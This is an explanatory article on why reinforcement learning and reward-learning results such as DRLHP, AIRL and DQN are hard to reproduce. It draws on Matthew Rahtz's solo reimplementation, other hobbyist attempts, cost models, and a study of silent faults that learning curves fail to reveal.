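# Why reinforcement learning results from small projects are hard to reproduce, and what reimplementing them shows

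## What does it mean to reproduce a reinforcement learning result?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves at a task by trying actions and collecting rewards. Researchers have used it to play video games from raw pixels, move simulated robots and beat people at Go, and companies now use it to train language models. Reward learning is a related field for tasks where nobody can write the reward as a formula, so the program infers it from human judgements or demonstrations. In both fields, a published result is usually a score, or a curve of scores over training, that one team's program reached on a set of tasks. Reproducing it roughly means that someone else gets the same result. But people use "reproduce" for at least three different activities, and success or failure means something different in each.

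### The loop, and where the training data come from

An RL problem has an agent and an environment. At each time step the agent observes the state of the environment and picks an action; the environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The rule by which the agent picks actions is its policy, these days usually a neural network. One stretch of this from a starting state to an end is an episode, and the sum of the rewards in it is the return. Training adjusts the policy so that the expected return goes up. (Most algorithms also discount, meaning that they count a reward slightly less the later it comes.)

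In a simple example, an agent starts in the third cell of a seven-cell corridor. Reaching the left end gives a reward of 1, reaching the right end gives 10, and either one ends the episode. Each step subtracts 0.1, so walking straight left gives a return of 0.8 after two steps, and walking straight right gives 9.6 after four. An untrained policy steps left or right with equal probability, so about two episodes in three finish at the left end. There is about a 13% chance that the first five all do. If that happens, the training algorithm has seen only the left end's reward, and it shifts the policy towards going left, say to 80%. The agent then reaches the right end in only one episode out of 273 on average, so it rarely gets the experience that would correct the policy.

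An RL agent learns from data that its own policy produces, so its early mistakes affect the data it learns from later. A program that learns to sort photographs trains on the same photographs whatever mistakes it makes. *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone, 2018) describes a "cascading effect" in which a small difference between two agents' early experiences grows as their training data diverge. Two runs of one program that differ only in the seed, the number that starts the program's random choices, can therefore end with very different results. In the corridor, one run might settle at 0.8 and the other at 9.6, even though neither has a bug.

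### Learning the reward from comparisons

The corridor's reward can be stated in a sentence, but a good backflip is hard to define in terms of joint angles, even though anybody can recognise one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) addresses this problem. Its method, DRLHP, is an ancestor of the human-feedback training now used for language models, and several small teams have tried to rebuild it.

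1. The current policy acts in the environment, and the program cuts clips of one to two seconds out of the recordings.
2. A person watches two clips and says which is better, or that they are equally good, or that the two defy comparison (the program throws such pairs away).
3. The program fits a reward model, a neural network that assigns a reward to each moment of a clip, to all the comparisons collected so far.
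4. An ordinary RL algorithm trains the policy to maximise the predicted reward.
5. The changed policy produces new clips, and the cycle repeats. In the original system the parts ran side by side, without waiting for each other.

Nobody ever gives the reward model a number to imitate. It has to find rewards that would explain the choices, and a formula links the two. Write R1 for the predicted reward summed over clip 1, and R2 for the same sum over clip 2. Then

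P(the person prefers clip 1) = exp(R1) / (exp(R1) + exp(R2))

If the rewards in clip 1 sum to R1 = 2 and those in clip 2 sum to R2 = 1, the predicted probability that a person picks clip 1 is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73. If the person picks clip 1, the penalty in training is −log 0.73, about 0.31. If the person picks clip 2, the penalty is −log 0.27, about 1.31, and the fitting procedure moves the two sums towards each other and eventually past each other. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, with the difference between two players' ratings predicting who wins. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, which lowers the 0.73 to 0.71.

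Only the difference between the reward sums R1 and R2 matters. Sums of 102 and 101 give the same 0.73 as any other pair in which R1 is larger by 1, so when the clips are equal in length, the comparisons don't determine the zero point of the reward scale. The program therefore has to fix the zero point and the scale by convention. The Atari experiments used a reward standard deviation of 0.05, and the robotics experiments used 1.

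The working system has many more parts like this. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different samples of the comparisons and averaged their outputs. They showed people the pairs on which the three models disagreed most. They kept adjusting the regularisation, which limits overfitting, so that the error on held-out comparisons stayed between 1.1 and 1.5 times the error on the training comparisons. They collected a quarter of the robotics labels before training started, then asked for labels less often as training went on. It isn't obvious which of these matter. In their own tests, picking pairs by disagreement made results worse on some tasks. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues extended the method in 2018 in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, and dropped that step because it did no better than picking pairs at random and slowed the program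 down.

### What the 2017 paper reported

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" reports that, on eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons per task came close to what ordinary RL reached with the true reward. Christiano and colleagues also replaced the person with a synthetic oracle, a program that always prefers the clip with the higher true reward. With 1,400 of its answers, the agents did slightly better than agents that received the true reward directly. The researchers first guessed that the learned reward gives more useful guidance along the way. The conference version adds that the scale of the rewards or a setting of the RL algorithm might explain the result instead. Anyone hoping to match the numbers should be wary, because even the people who built the system could not say which part of it produced this result.

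Results on seven Atari games were more mixed. With 5,500 human comparisons per game, the agent beat the ordinary RL baseline in the driving game Enduro, because people rewarded any progress towards passing a car. In Q*bert, it never got past the first level. With synthetic answers, agents came close to ordinary RL or matched it in BeamRider and Pong. They improved a lot in Space Invaders and Breakout but never matched ordinary RL.

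The backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour. A simulated cheetah learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons, and an Enduro agent learned to stay level with the other cars from about 1,300. The researchers judged these three behaviors themselves, and the evidence is video because no true score exists for them. Across the benchmark experiments with real people, human time ranged from 30 minutes to five hours, and people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did.

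Some experimental details matter a great deal to anyone trying to reproduce the curves. Each human-feedback curve shows a single run, whereas the synthetic curves average five runs in robotics and three in Atari. An author, not a contractor, gave the feedback on two of the robotics tasks, and the curve for a third is irregular because one contractor strayed from the labelling schedule. The team also changed the environments. Normally an episode ends when the robot falls over, which tells the agent something about the task, so the team replaced such endings with a penalty. This also avoided termination bias, the tendency of a learned reward to encourage longer or shorter episodes. Anyone who runs DRLHP on the standard versions of these tasks is therefore running a different experiment, perhaps without noticing.

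"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" reports that when comparisons were collected only at the start of training, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which made the rallies very long. The reward model had been trained only on the behavior of an early policy, and as the policy changed, it met situations that the old comparisons didn't cover. A reimplementation that collects comparisons at the wrong time can therefore fail even if its formula is right.

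Clip comparisons are still in use. *SP3O* (2026), for example, describes a method that uses them without a reward model, estimating the difference between two clips' returns from the preferences.

### Learning the reward from demonstrations

GAIL and AIRL learn from recordings of an expert instead of comparisons. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced GAIL, which alternates between training a classifier to tell the agent's behaviour from the expert's and training the policy to fool it. In tests on nine control tasks, GAIL nearly always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance on the harder ones, though directly copying the expert's actions needed less data on one task. If the policy imitates the expert perfectly, the classifier outputs 0.5 everywhere, so it can't serve as a reward in another environment. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial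 Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) introduced AIRL, which structures the classifier so that a reward can be extracted from it. The classifier contains a function f, which is the sum of a reward g and a correction γh(s′) − h(s) that depends on the states before and after the action. The correction absorbs what is specific to the environment, and g is kept as the reward. In the paper's experiments, AIRL performed about as well as GAIL on the original tasks and far better when the environment was changed and a new policy was trained on the learned reward.

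### Three jobs under one name

Reproducing a reinforcement learning result can mean three things. A rerun means running the original code again. A reimplementation means writing new code from the paper's description and comparing the results, as Matthew Rahtz did on his own with "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (DRLHP). Replication of the claim means testing whether the paper's conclusion holds under a corrected or changed setup.

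Published terms are little help in keeping these apart. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society whose journals award badges for reproducible work, swapped its definitions of "reproducibility" and "replication" in 2020, according to its *New Changes to Badging Terminology*. ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* now defines reproducibility as getting the result with the authors' own materials, and replicability as getting it with independently developed materials. Nagarajan and colleagues use "replicability" for an exact repeat. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), by the organisers of a large machine-learning conference's reproducibility programme, uses "robust" for results obtained with new code. *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?* (2024) matches these distinctions most closely, with separate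 names for all three.

| Source | Rerun | Reimplementation | Replication of the claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACM, since 2020 | reproducibility | replicability | replicability |
| Nagarajan and colleagues | replicability, if the numbers are identical | reproducibility | no separate word |
| *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* | reproducible | robust | replicable or generalisable |
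| *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?* | dependent reproducibility | independent reproducibility | direct or conceptual replicability |

A successful rerun shows that the released code and settings produce roughly the published numbers, which rules out a mistyped table or a forgotten setting. It can't show that the method described in the paper produced those numbers, because the rerun repeats any bugs in the code. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024) points out that using the same code and data makes the same result more likely, but that the result may still be wrong. A rerun can also fail to match the published numbers when the original work contains no mistake. Nagarajan and colleagues controlled every random choice in an RL program, ran it on two machines, and got two different learning curves. With DRLHP, an exact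 rerun is possible only with the synthetic oracle, because new people give different answers and saved answers are useful only if the policy produces exactly the same clips. Often a rerun is impossible because no code or data was released, which *Position* (2026) treats as the bigger obstacle.

Reimplementing a result tests more than rerunning the original code. If someone else writes new code from the paper's text and reaches a similar score, the text is detailed enough to work from, and the result probably doesn't depend on an accident in the original program. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (2024) calls this work labour-intensive. If the score falls short, the new code may have a bug, the paper may omit a detail, or the original result may have been weak or lucky, and the low score alone isn't enough to tell which.

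The AIRL paper contains a small example of how the text itself can mislead. The classifier's output D is high for expert behaviour, and the step-by-step algorithm correctly gives the policy's reward as log D − log(1 − D). But where Fu and colleagues summarise the earlier method they build on, which uses the same kind of classifier, they reverse the two terms in the quantity to maximise. A policy trained on that version would learn to look as little like the expert as possible. GAIL's classifier is high for the agent and low for the expert, so anyone who combines code from the two methods has to flip a sign. If the sign is wrong, training continues without an error message, which programmers in the field call a silent fault.

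Replicating a claim means reaching the same conclusion, even if the numbers differ. *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (2020) similarly distinguishes experiments that give the same outcome from experiments that lead to the same conclusion. For example, in the 2018 follow-up to DRLHP, Ibarz and colleagues trained agents from comparisons alone, much as in 2017, but used an RL algorithm that estimates the value of each action instead of adjusting the policy directly. Their scores differed significantly from the 2017 scores, but they still concluded that learning a reward from comparisons works with comparable success under both algorithms. I would count this as a successful replication of the claim, even though it would fail as a reimplementation. It was not an independent replication, since three of the authors had also worked on the 2017 paper. A failure to replicate the claim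 this way would be harder to interpret, because a claim can be true of the original setup and false of a slightly different one.

### What counts as a small project

A small project here means one or a few people who can afford only a few runs, on rented or shared computers, and have no access to the original team's code or staff. Without the code they can't rerun the original experiment, so they usually reimplement the method, then try to replicate the claim if they have time and money left.

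A small project can usually afford a single run, but reproducing a paper's results takes many. Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run took about a day on a rented single-GPU machine and cost about $25 in computing, plus about $36 for five hours of labelling at the US minimum wage. Reproducing one synthetic-label curve for each of the seven games, averaged over three runs as in the paper, takes 21 runs. At the same rates, that is about $525 and three weeks on one machine, not counting comparisons with ordinary RL or reruns after bugs. Running each game once reduces this to $175 and a week, but then there is no second run to show whether a bad score came from the code or the random seed.

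## What does it cost one person to rebuild a reward-learning paper?

Matthew Rahtz rebuilt DRLHP alone, as a side project, and described it in *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (2018). He did it because he had seen people recommend reproducing papers to get better at machine learning. It took about eight months, though he had expected about three and thought that was pessimistic. He was horrified to find that he had also spent about $850 on rented computers.

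Some of the delay came from other things in Rahtz's life rather than from RL. He suggests doubling even a pessimistic time estimate for side projects. But he also tracked his hours, and most of the work was debugging. Getting the program to work on a supposedly simple environment took four times as long as writing the first version.

### Where the money went

Rahtz used Google Compute Engine, which rents out general-purpose virtual machines, and his university's cluster, which had no graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that speed up neural networks). He also used FloydHub, which was a cloud service for machine learning. It automatically saved the code, command and output of every run, which he valued highly in a project this long.

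| Provider | GPU time | CPU time | Cost to him |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google Compute Engine | 150 hours | 7,700 core-hours | about $650 |
| FloydHub | 292 hours | none listed | about $200 |
| University cluster | none | 1,500 hours on 4 to 16 cores | nothing |

Most of the Compute Engine bill was for CPUs. A GPU machine cost about $0.85 an hour, so 150 hours came to roughly $130. That leaves about $520 for the 7,700 core-hours, or about 7 cents each. He also used between 6,000 and 24,000 core-hours on the cluster, which would have cost another $400 to $1,600 at the same rate. Someone without a university account would therefore have paid roughly $1,250 to $2,500 at 2018 prices, instead of $850.

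Training the finished program once on each of Rahtz's three milestones costs a little under $20 at the rates he paid, or about 2% of what he spent. The rest went on runs that failed, runs that tested an idea, and repeats. *Learning from Human Preferences*, the notes published with his code, lists the milestones and their training times. Moving a dot to the middle of a square takes about an hour on a machine with a GPU. Pong takes about 13 hours on 16 cores, and the driving game Enduro takes about two and a half hours on a GPU machine with a person answering questions.

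### Two bugs that accuracy didn't reveal

After Rahtz finished the basic implementation, training didn't succeed, and it took him a couple of months to find out why. The program had two mistakes in normalisation, which means shifting and scaling numbers so that they have a mean of zero and a standard spread. The program feeds what the agent sees into two training loops, one for the policy and one for the reward model, and Rahtz had forgotten to normalise the pixels for the reward model. The program also incorrectly normalised the rewards that model produced.

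He found the cause almost by accident. He gave the program the difference between successive frames instead of the frames themselves, and it worked much better. He was tempted to keep the change and move on, but he couldn't see why it should matter so much in such a simple environment. Then he realised that subtracting one frame from the next sets the unchanging background to zero, which is part of what normalisation should have done.

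Throughout all this, the reward model's accuracy looked fine. Accuracy here is the share of pairs for which the model gives the higher total reward to the clip that the person (or the synthetic oracle) preferred. It leaves out most of what the policy needs. Rahtz's program normalises the reward model's raw outputs before passing them to the policy, but accuracy depends only on the raw outputs, so a mistake in the normalising step can't change it.

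Even the raw outputs can be poor while accuracy is high. Suppose a clip has four moments, and the agent hits the ball in the third. One reward model gives the moments 0, 0, 1 and 0, and another gives them 0.25 each. Both totals are 1, so if the models also give the other clip the same total, they predict the same preference with the same confidence. But only the first model's rewards show the policy which moment was good. Something like this may explain why the unnormalised pixels did so much harm without hurting accuracy, although Rahtz doesn't explain the mechanism.

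The second bug involved dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that it doesn't rely too heavily on any one of them. The reward model processes the two clips of a pair with two copies of one network that share all their weights. Dropout has to switch off the same parts in both copies for the comparison to be fair. During a final clean-up, Rahtz discovered that his program was choosing the parts separately for each copy. Correcting this broke training completely, even though the reward model's accuracy still looked exactly the same.

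So his working system had depended on a mistake. He doesn't explain why. Perhaps using different dropout in the two copies added noise to every comparison, which forced the reward model to separate good clips from bad ones by a wider margin. With the same dropout in both copies, much of that noise cancels out. Somebody who used his other settings but implemented dropout correctly from the start might have ended up with a system that didn't work, and spent weeks looking for a nonexistent bug.

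Both mistakes were silent faults, and so was a third, a multithreading bug that made Rahtz's program process slightly fewer frames per second over time. He noticed the small decline but ignored it for several months.

### Debugging when each run takes ten hours

In most programming, a change takes seconds to test, so it makes sense to try the first idea that comes to mind rather than spend 15 minutes considering every possible cause of a bug. Rahtz kept this habit when his runs took ten hours. He would start a run in the evening to test an idea, find in the morning that it hadn't worked, and start another. He could spend a week this way without solving the problem.

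Thinking before the next run can save several nights of testing. Suppose a failed run has eight equally likely explanations. Testing one each night takes between four and five nights on average. If each run can rule out half of the remaining explanations, three nights are enough. A single run that records the right three yes-or-no measurements can tell all eight apart, because three such answers have eight combinations. Working out which measurements to record might take an hour, which is well worth it when runs take all night but not when they take seconds.

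Rahtz changed his habits accordingly. At one stage he spent several days thinking, without starting any runs, until he was confident in a hypothesis. He kept a detailed log of his work, his thoughts about the current problem, the question each run was meant to answer, and the results. The log took a lot of time, but he could find some bugs only by comparing observations made days or weeks apart. He also began to record as many measurements per run as he could. The most useful was the policy's entropy, a measure of how random its choices are. It showed much sooner than the scores did whether training was making progress.

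Before starting a run, he asked himself how surprised he would be if it failed. If the answer was "not very", he imagined that it had already failed, identified the likely cause, fixed it, and asked himself again.

His other advice is meant to reduce the number of places where a bug could be. He recommends choosing papers with few interacting parts, which rules out DRLHP itself. He also warns against writing the RL algorithm yourself when it's only one component of a larger system, because you won't know whether a failure comes from the algorithm or from the rest. The RL code in his own program is based on OpenAI's published implementation. The program can also train on a game's true reward, so you can check the policy training before adding the reward model.

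### Three seeds, three times the bill

Near the end of the project, Rahtz thought everything was basically working and started writing automatic tests, but training failed in the dot environment, the simplest he had. He ran three more copies of the job that had once succeeded, and only one worked. The settings he had considered good had succeeded the first time partly by luck.

From then on he had to run everything several times with different seeds, and he worked out what that meant for Pong:

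- One run used 16 workers (copies of the game played in parallel) for about 10 hours, or 160 hours of processor time.
- Three seeds took 480 hours of processor time, which is 20 days.
- FloydHub charged about $0.50 an hour for an eight-core machine, so a 10-hour run cost about $5 and three seeds about $15.

The processor hours and the dollars don't quite match, since 160 hours assumes a full core for each of the 16 workers and the price is for eight cores. If the workers really kept 16 cores busy, the cost would be closer to $10 a run. Either way the sums look small until one remembers that they are the price of testing a single idea. Three runs aren't even a safe test. If a correct program trains successfully one time in three, all three runs will fail about 30% of the time, and its programmer will go looking for a bug. (How many runs it takes to compare two methods is a harder statistical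 question.)

### What he had after eight months

Rahtz trained agents on the dot environment and Pong using synthetic preferences, and used his own preferences to train an Enduro agent to stay alongside other cars. That covers two of the seven Atari games in the paper and none of the eight robotics tasks. He also added a time limit to Enduro to keep the weather constant, because Christiano and colleagues had noted that background changes confused the agent.

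He managed this with a simpler system than the paper's. His version uses one reward model instead of several and picks clips at random, since early experiments suggested that training was more likely to succeed that way. It asks for preferences at a constant rate and uses dropout as its only regularisation. The parts he left out are therefore not necessary for those three results, though some might matter on harder tasks.

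Rahtz also left out the paper's assumption that 10% of the human answers are random, because he couldn't see how to add it in a way that would affect training. The assumption does affect training, because it makes a mistaken click change the model much less. If the reward model gives a probability of 0.001 to the clip that the person then picks, the ordinary penalty is −log 0.001, or about 6.9. With the assumption, the probability becomes 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.05, and the penalty is only about 3.0. His notes now include a pointer to a later discussion of this. The paper explains the idea in a couple of sentences, and Rahtz, a capable programmer who had spent months on the method, still didn't see how to turn them into code.

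In 2020, researchers at UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI built a refactored version of Rahtz's code, but he had started the project to get better at research and wasn't sure it had worked. He thought his engineering had improved a lot, since he could recognise common RL mistakes and had a much better way of working. But he decided that research depends more on finding interesting ideas that are concrete enough to try, and months of debugging had given him little practice at that. Reading influential papers and writing critical summaries of them might have taught him more. He suggests that people who want both skills find an interesting paper with clean code and build an extension to it.

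### Other people's attempts

In *GPT-2 Preference Learning*, Gwern Branwen, an independent writer and researcher, describes trying to make GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, write better poems and music. He used code that OpenAI had released for training the model on human preferences. He reasoned that good poetry is like the backflip in this respect, and that a network might do better by learning from a critic than by imitating a mixed set of examples.

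He rated the poems himself, spending more than 40 hours on 7,429 ratings over about three months. He averaged about 19 seconds per rating, while the people who made 5,500 comparisons in five hours for Christiano and colleagues averaged a little over three seconds each. Judging a poem takes longer than judging a short clip of Pong. At the US minimum wage, his rating time alone would have cost about $290.

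He ran the code on his own two graphics cards, and a run could take 24 hours or more. He lost time to a rule in the code that penalised any text without a full stop. The rule makes sense for English prose, but music notation and many poems don't use full stops, so the penalty doesn't measure their quality. Again, the program ran without an error message.

Branwen finally compared samples from before and after the preference training without knowing which was which. The trained version won 93 of 210 comparisons, slightly fewer than the 105 expected by chance but within the range of random variation. He concluded that the project had failed. His experience shows that having working code doesn't remove the work, since most of what the project took was his own time rating samples. The failure isn't evidence against DRLHP or OpenAI's results with language models, because he was applying existing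 code to new material.

AE Studio, a software consultancy, set out to write a version of DRLHP that one person could run and understand. The parts of the original system run at the same time, so when the only labeller takes a break, the reward model and the policy keep training on old labels and may overfit to them. AE Studio's program instead collects a batch of clips, waits for the person to label them all, trains the reward model and then the policy, each for a fixed time, and starts again. The training code is less than 600 lines long.

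The company's developers first tried Cart Pole, a standard exercise in which a cart moves left and right to balance a pole. After one round of labels, the agent kept the pole up but drifted to the left. After a second round, it hardly drifted. The whole process took less than 30 minutes.

The agents did less well on two Atari games. In Donkey Kong, the agent learned to move right towards the first ladder and then got stuck. In Pong, it returned the ball fairly well in the lower half of the screen but always lost the point in the upper half. The developers thought more training would probably fix both, but they had written the code for teaching and decided not to spend the time. They may well be right, but an undertrained agent can look the same as one with a silent fault, and they would have had to train for longer to find out which they had.

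It is unclear how much of the difficulty comes from learning the reward and how much from RL itself. In *Pong from Pixels Without Reading Pong from Pixels*, a recent maths and physics graduate describes teaching a program to play Pong with the game's own score as the reward. He wrote DQN, an early deep RL algorithm for Atari games, directly from the original paper. After an eight-hour run, the agent played no better than random. He then changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999, and the agent clearly learned to return the ball. A point scored 100 steps later counts for 37% of its value at 0.99 and 90% at 0.999. This plausibly explains the improvement, but he ran each setting only once, so it may have been luck. After a run three times as long, the agent still lost most of its games.

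Two more accounts concern RL without a learned reward. In *Reinforcement Learning with OpenAI's Spinning Up*, a learner logged 360 hours over six months studying and reimplementing standard algorithms from OpenAI's free course. In *DQN Maze Solver*, a researcher planned to spend an hour setting up a toy grid world and spent 30 hours, even though an AI assistant wrote most of the code.

| Project | Learned reward? | Time | Money | Outcome |
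| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rahtz | yes | about 8 months, part-time | about $850 | dot, Pong and Enduro worked |
| Branwen | yes | about 3 months, with over 40 hours of rating | own two graphics cards | no improvement |
| AE Studio | yes | under 30 minutes to train Cart Pole; working hours not given | not given | Cart Pole worked, Pong and Donkey Kong got stuck |
| *Pong from Pixels Without Reading Pong from Pixels* | no | at least 19 hours, plus adjustments between runs | own computers | learned, but lost most games |

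Averages from such a table would be misleading because there are only a few of these self-published accounts, their writers chose to publish them, and they counted different things. People seldom write about a project they gave up after two weeks, and they have little to report if they finished in a weekend. The accounts can still show where the costs come from, because the same causes appear in several of them.

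### A simple cost model

A debugging cycle is one round of forming an idea, running the program to test it and looking at the result. The computing bill is then roughly

cost = debugging cycles × hours per run × seeds × price per hour

With Rahtz's Pong figures, one cycle costs $15 (10 hours × 3 seeds × $0.50 an hour), so $850 pays for about 57 cycles. His actual runs varied more than that, and he often ran only one seed before he knew about the seed problem. But 57 is a believable number of things to try in eight months.

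For calendar time, seeds drop out if they run in parallel, and the time spent thinking comes in:

time = debugging cycles × (hours per run + hours of thinking)

A person with an hour to spare each evening can do at most one ten-hour run per day, so 57 cycles take about two months even if no cycle needs more than a day. When a real person gives the feedback, each cycle may also need new labels. Rahtz's Enduro training takes two and a half hours with new labels and half an hour with saved ones.

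The terms multiply, so the total can become very large. Rainbow, a 2017 algorithm that combines several improvements to DQN, takes about five days to train on one Atari game. According to Google's *Reducing the Computational Cost of Deep Reinforcement Learning Research* (2021), five runs on each of the 57 standard games take about 34,200 GPU hours, which covers only a single cycle with no bugs.

Run length is the easiest factor to reduce. In *Spinning Up as a Deep RL Researcher*, Achiam (2018) advised beginners to debug on simple environments where a run takes less than five minutes. Google's researchers used small control tasks that train in 10 to 20 minutes. At that speed, a person can test more ideas in a day than Rahtz could in a month of overnight Pong runs. The drawback is that code can pass on an easy task and still have a problem. AE Studio's code passed on Cart Pole, but its developers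 still couldn't be sure about Pong.

By 2026, faster software has also shortened long training runs. PufferAI reports that its free RL library, *PufferLib 3.0*, trains at four million steps per second. At that speed, the 20 million steps in Rahtz's Pong recipe would take five seconds instead of 13 hours. DRLHP on Atari will run far slower, because the game emulator, the image-processing network and the reward model all take time, but the speed helps anyone debugging on simpler tasks.

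Writing the first version is also faster now that AI assistants can do much of it, but this saves only a modest amount of time. In Rahtz's project, getting the simple environment to work took four times as long as the writing, so eliminating the writing would have shortened the two stages together by only a fifth. The 30 hours in *DQN Maze Solver* fit this pattern, though one toy project is weak evidence. The larger saving would come from AI systems that also do the debugging, and developers are already training agents to redo published experiments, as in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026).

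Each extra seed costs less to run than it did, but the number needed hasn't fallen, because it depends on how much an algorithm's results vary from run to run. Labelling by hand hasn't become faster either. A person still has to watch both clips or read both poems, so Branwen's 40 hours would still be about 40 hours today.

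## Why do two implementations of the same algorithm give different results?

New code can do exactly what the paper describes and still score lower than the published result, because the original program also did something the paper doesn't mention. The programmer usually suspects a bug that raises no error. Unlike a bug, leaving out an unmentioned choice is a mistake only if you want to match the original, and some of those choices turn out to be useless or even wrong.

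### Missing fish and lost lives

People who rebuilt DQN, the early Atari algorithm, ran into both problems. OpenAI (2017) released its own version with a note about the bugs its developers had found. Their agent had been playing the underwater game Seaquest badly, and when they looked at the images the network received, the fish were missing. The program converted the screen to grey to save computation, and a wrong weight for green had made the fish disappear.

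OpenAI also looked at ten popular reimplementations of RL algorithms. In six of them, users had found subtle bugs that the code's author confirmed. Some bugs made the program ignore the training signal from certain examples, and others inflated the reported scores. OpenAI doesn't explain how it picked the ten, so six in ten isn't a reliable estimate of how often public RL code has bugs. Still, someone writing a private reimplementation has to find its bugs alone, without the many users that popular code has.

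A single ambiguous sentence in a paper can also cause a fault. The DQN paper recommends clipping "the error term" to between −1 and 1. This refers to the gradient of the loss, but it can be read as the error itself, which is the gap between the network's estimate of an action's value and the target for that estimate. The loss is half the error squared, so an error of 5 gives a gradient of 5. Clipping the gradient reduces it to 1, so the network is corrected in a smaller step. Clipping the error before squaring it makes the loss 0.5 for any error above 1, so the gradient is zero and the network learns nothing from its largest errors. OpenAI found this fault in a public implementation and thought the wrong reading was the more natural one.

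Roderick, MacGlashan and Tellex (2017), in *Implementing the Deep Q-Network*, described rebuilding DQN and listed choices that the paper mentions briefly or not at all:

- During training, the original program treats the loss of a life as the end of the episode.
- The paper's pseudocode suggests a learning update after every step, but the original program makes one every four steps.
- The paper cites a standard method for sizing the updates, called RMSProp, but the program uses a variant of it. Roderick and colleagues used the standard version and had to lower the learning rate from 0.00025 to 0.00005.

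DeepMind's released code contains all three, which made reimplementation much easier than working from the text alone. Treating a lost life as the end of the episode makes a large difference. The program then sets the expected future reward to zero when a life is lost, so the agent learns to avoid losing lives above all else. In Seaquest, agents trained this way did much better throughout training. In Breakout they learned faster, but agents trained without it reached similar scores about halfway through, with more variation.

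| Game | Roderick and colleagues | Original DQN |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pong | 19.7 | 18.9 |
| Breakout | 339 | 401 |
| Seaquest | 6,309 | 5,286 |

Roderick and colleagues attribute the remaining differences to the update method and learning rate. That's plausible, but the way they chose which network to score may also contribute. A DQN agent that averages over 400 in Breakout can drop to about 200 after more training. Like the original team, they dealt with this by saving the network that did best in tests during training, so each score in the table also depends on how high the agent's fluctuating test scores happened to get.

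### Why training hides the problem

Most software gives visibly wrong output when part of it is wrong. An RL program partly makes up for its own bugs, because it searches for whatever policy earns the most reward given the inputs it gets. If each action takes effect one step late, the policy can learn to act a step earlier. An agent that can't see the fish in a game can still learn to avoid whatever else is on the screen. The score goes up during training, as the programmer expects, but not as far as it should.

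Scores vary so much from seed to seed that a programmer can mistake a modest shortfall caused by a bug for bad luck. The programmer can also blame a badly chosen setting and adjust the settings until the score recovers, which leaves the bug in the code. OpenAI advises fixing bugs before tuning for this reason. By the time Rahtz found his dropout bug, his other settings worked only with the bug in place.

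### How much a learning curve misses

Gou and Lu (2026), in *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning*, measured this by deliberately putting faults into a working program. In many RL systems, the environment and the training code run in separate processes or on separate machines, and send each other observations, actions and rewards. Gou and Lu altered these messages. They trained agents with PPO, from the popular library Stable-Baselines3, on four simulated tasks: swinging a pendulum upright (Pendulum), making a robot run (HalfCheetah), making a robot hop (Hopper), and pushing an object to a goal with a seven-joint arm (Pusher).

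Each faulty run contained one of these kinds of fault:

- An observation, action or reward was wrong, because the program replaced it with zeros, with the value from the previous step or with the value from another copy of the environment, or rounded it to a lower precision.
- The program cut actions to half their range.
- It invented the end of an episode, left out a time limit, or reported a time limit as a real ending.
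- It skipped a step and made up the response.

There were 21 faults on three of the tasks and 23 on Hopper, where the episode ends if the robot falls over. Each fault was tested at three levels, affecting a single value, 1% of values or all values, and Pendulum had two further levels. Each combination was run with three seeds, for a total of 900 runs.

Gou and Lu then tested whether ordinary checks of the learning curve would reveal the faults. The first check was whether the return had risen by a fixed amount during training. When a fault affected no more than 10% of values, this caught at most one run in ten on any task. Even when every value was wrong, it caught only between 33% and 48% of runs. The second check compared the final return with those of ten fault-free runs and flagged it if it was more than three standard deviations from their average. Unless every value was wrong, this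 caught at most 21% of runs. Of the 900 runs, 728 passed both checks.

Variation between seeds explains most of the difference in results. On HalfCheetah, changing one value moved the final return by a median of 85 points, while the standard deviation between seeds was 146. On Pendulum, the median change was 15 points and the standard deviation was 11, so even there the effect was about as large as the variation between seeds.

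Perhaps the curves were misleading and a proper test would have exposed the bad policies. Gou and Lu ran every final policy for 50 episodes in a clean environment. Of the 728 runs that had passed both curve checks, 723 scored no more than three standard deviations below the fault-free runs. The five exceptions were all on Pendulum, and there were too few fault-free runs to tell whether the faults or unlucky seeds were responsible. So the curves missed these faults mainly because the policies were still good. (Three standard deviations is a wide margin, though, and a fault could cost a policy something and still pass.)

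This is reassuring for someone who only wants a working agent, but less so for someone who wants to reproduce a number or compare two methods, because the faults still changed the experiment. In 888 of the 900 runs, the final network differed from the one that the same seed produced without the fault. Faults in the reward also changed the returns that the program reported. In the worst case, with every reward set to zero, the training log showed a return of 0, the best possible score on Pendulum, while the policies' true scores were between −1,196 and −1,639.

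Checking the experiment itself worked much better than checking its outcome. Gou and Lu recorded what the environment sent and received at every step, separately recorded the same for the training code, and compared the two records. This "step ledger" caught the fault in all 585 faulty runs where they kept it, and showed where the fault had started. It raised no false alarms and added a median of 3% to the training time on Pendulum. They didn't keep it on HalfCheetah. Because they defined a fault as a difference between the two sides, the comparison was bound to find every fault. Their test instead showed that the method is practical. It also needs no fault-free run for comparison, which a person rebuilding someone else's work won't have.

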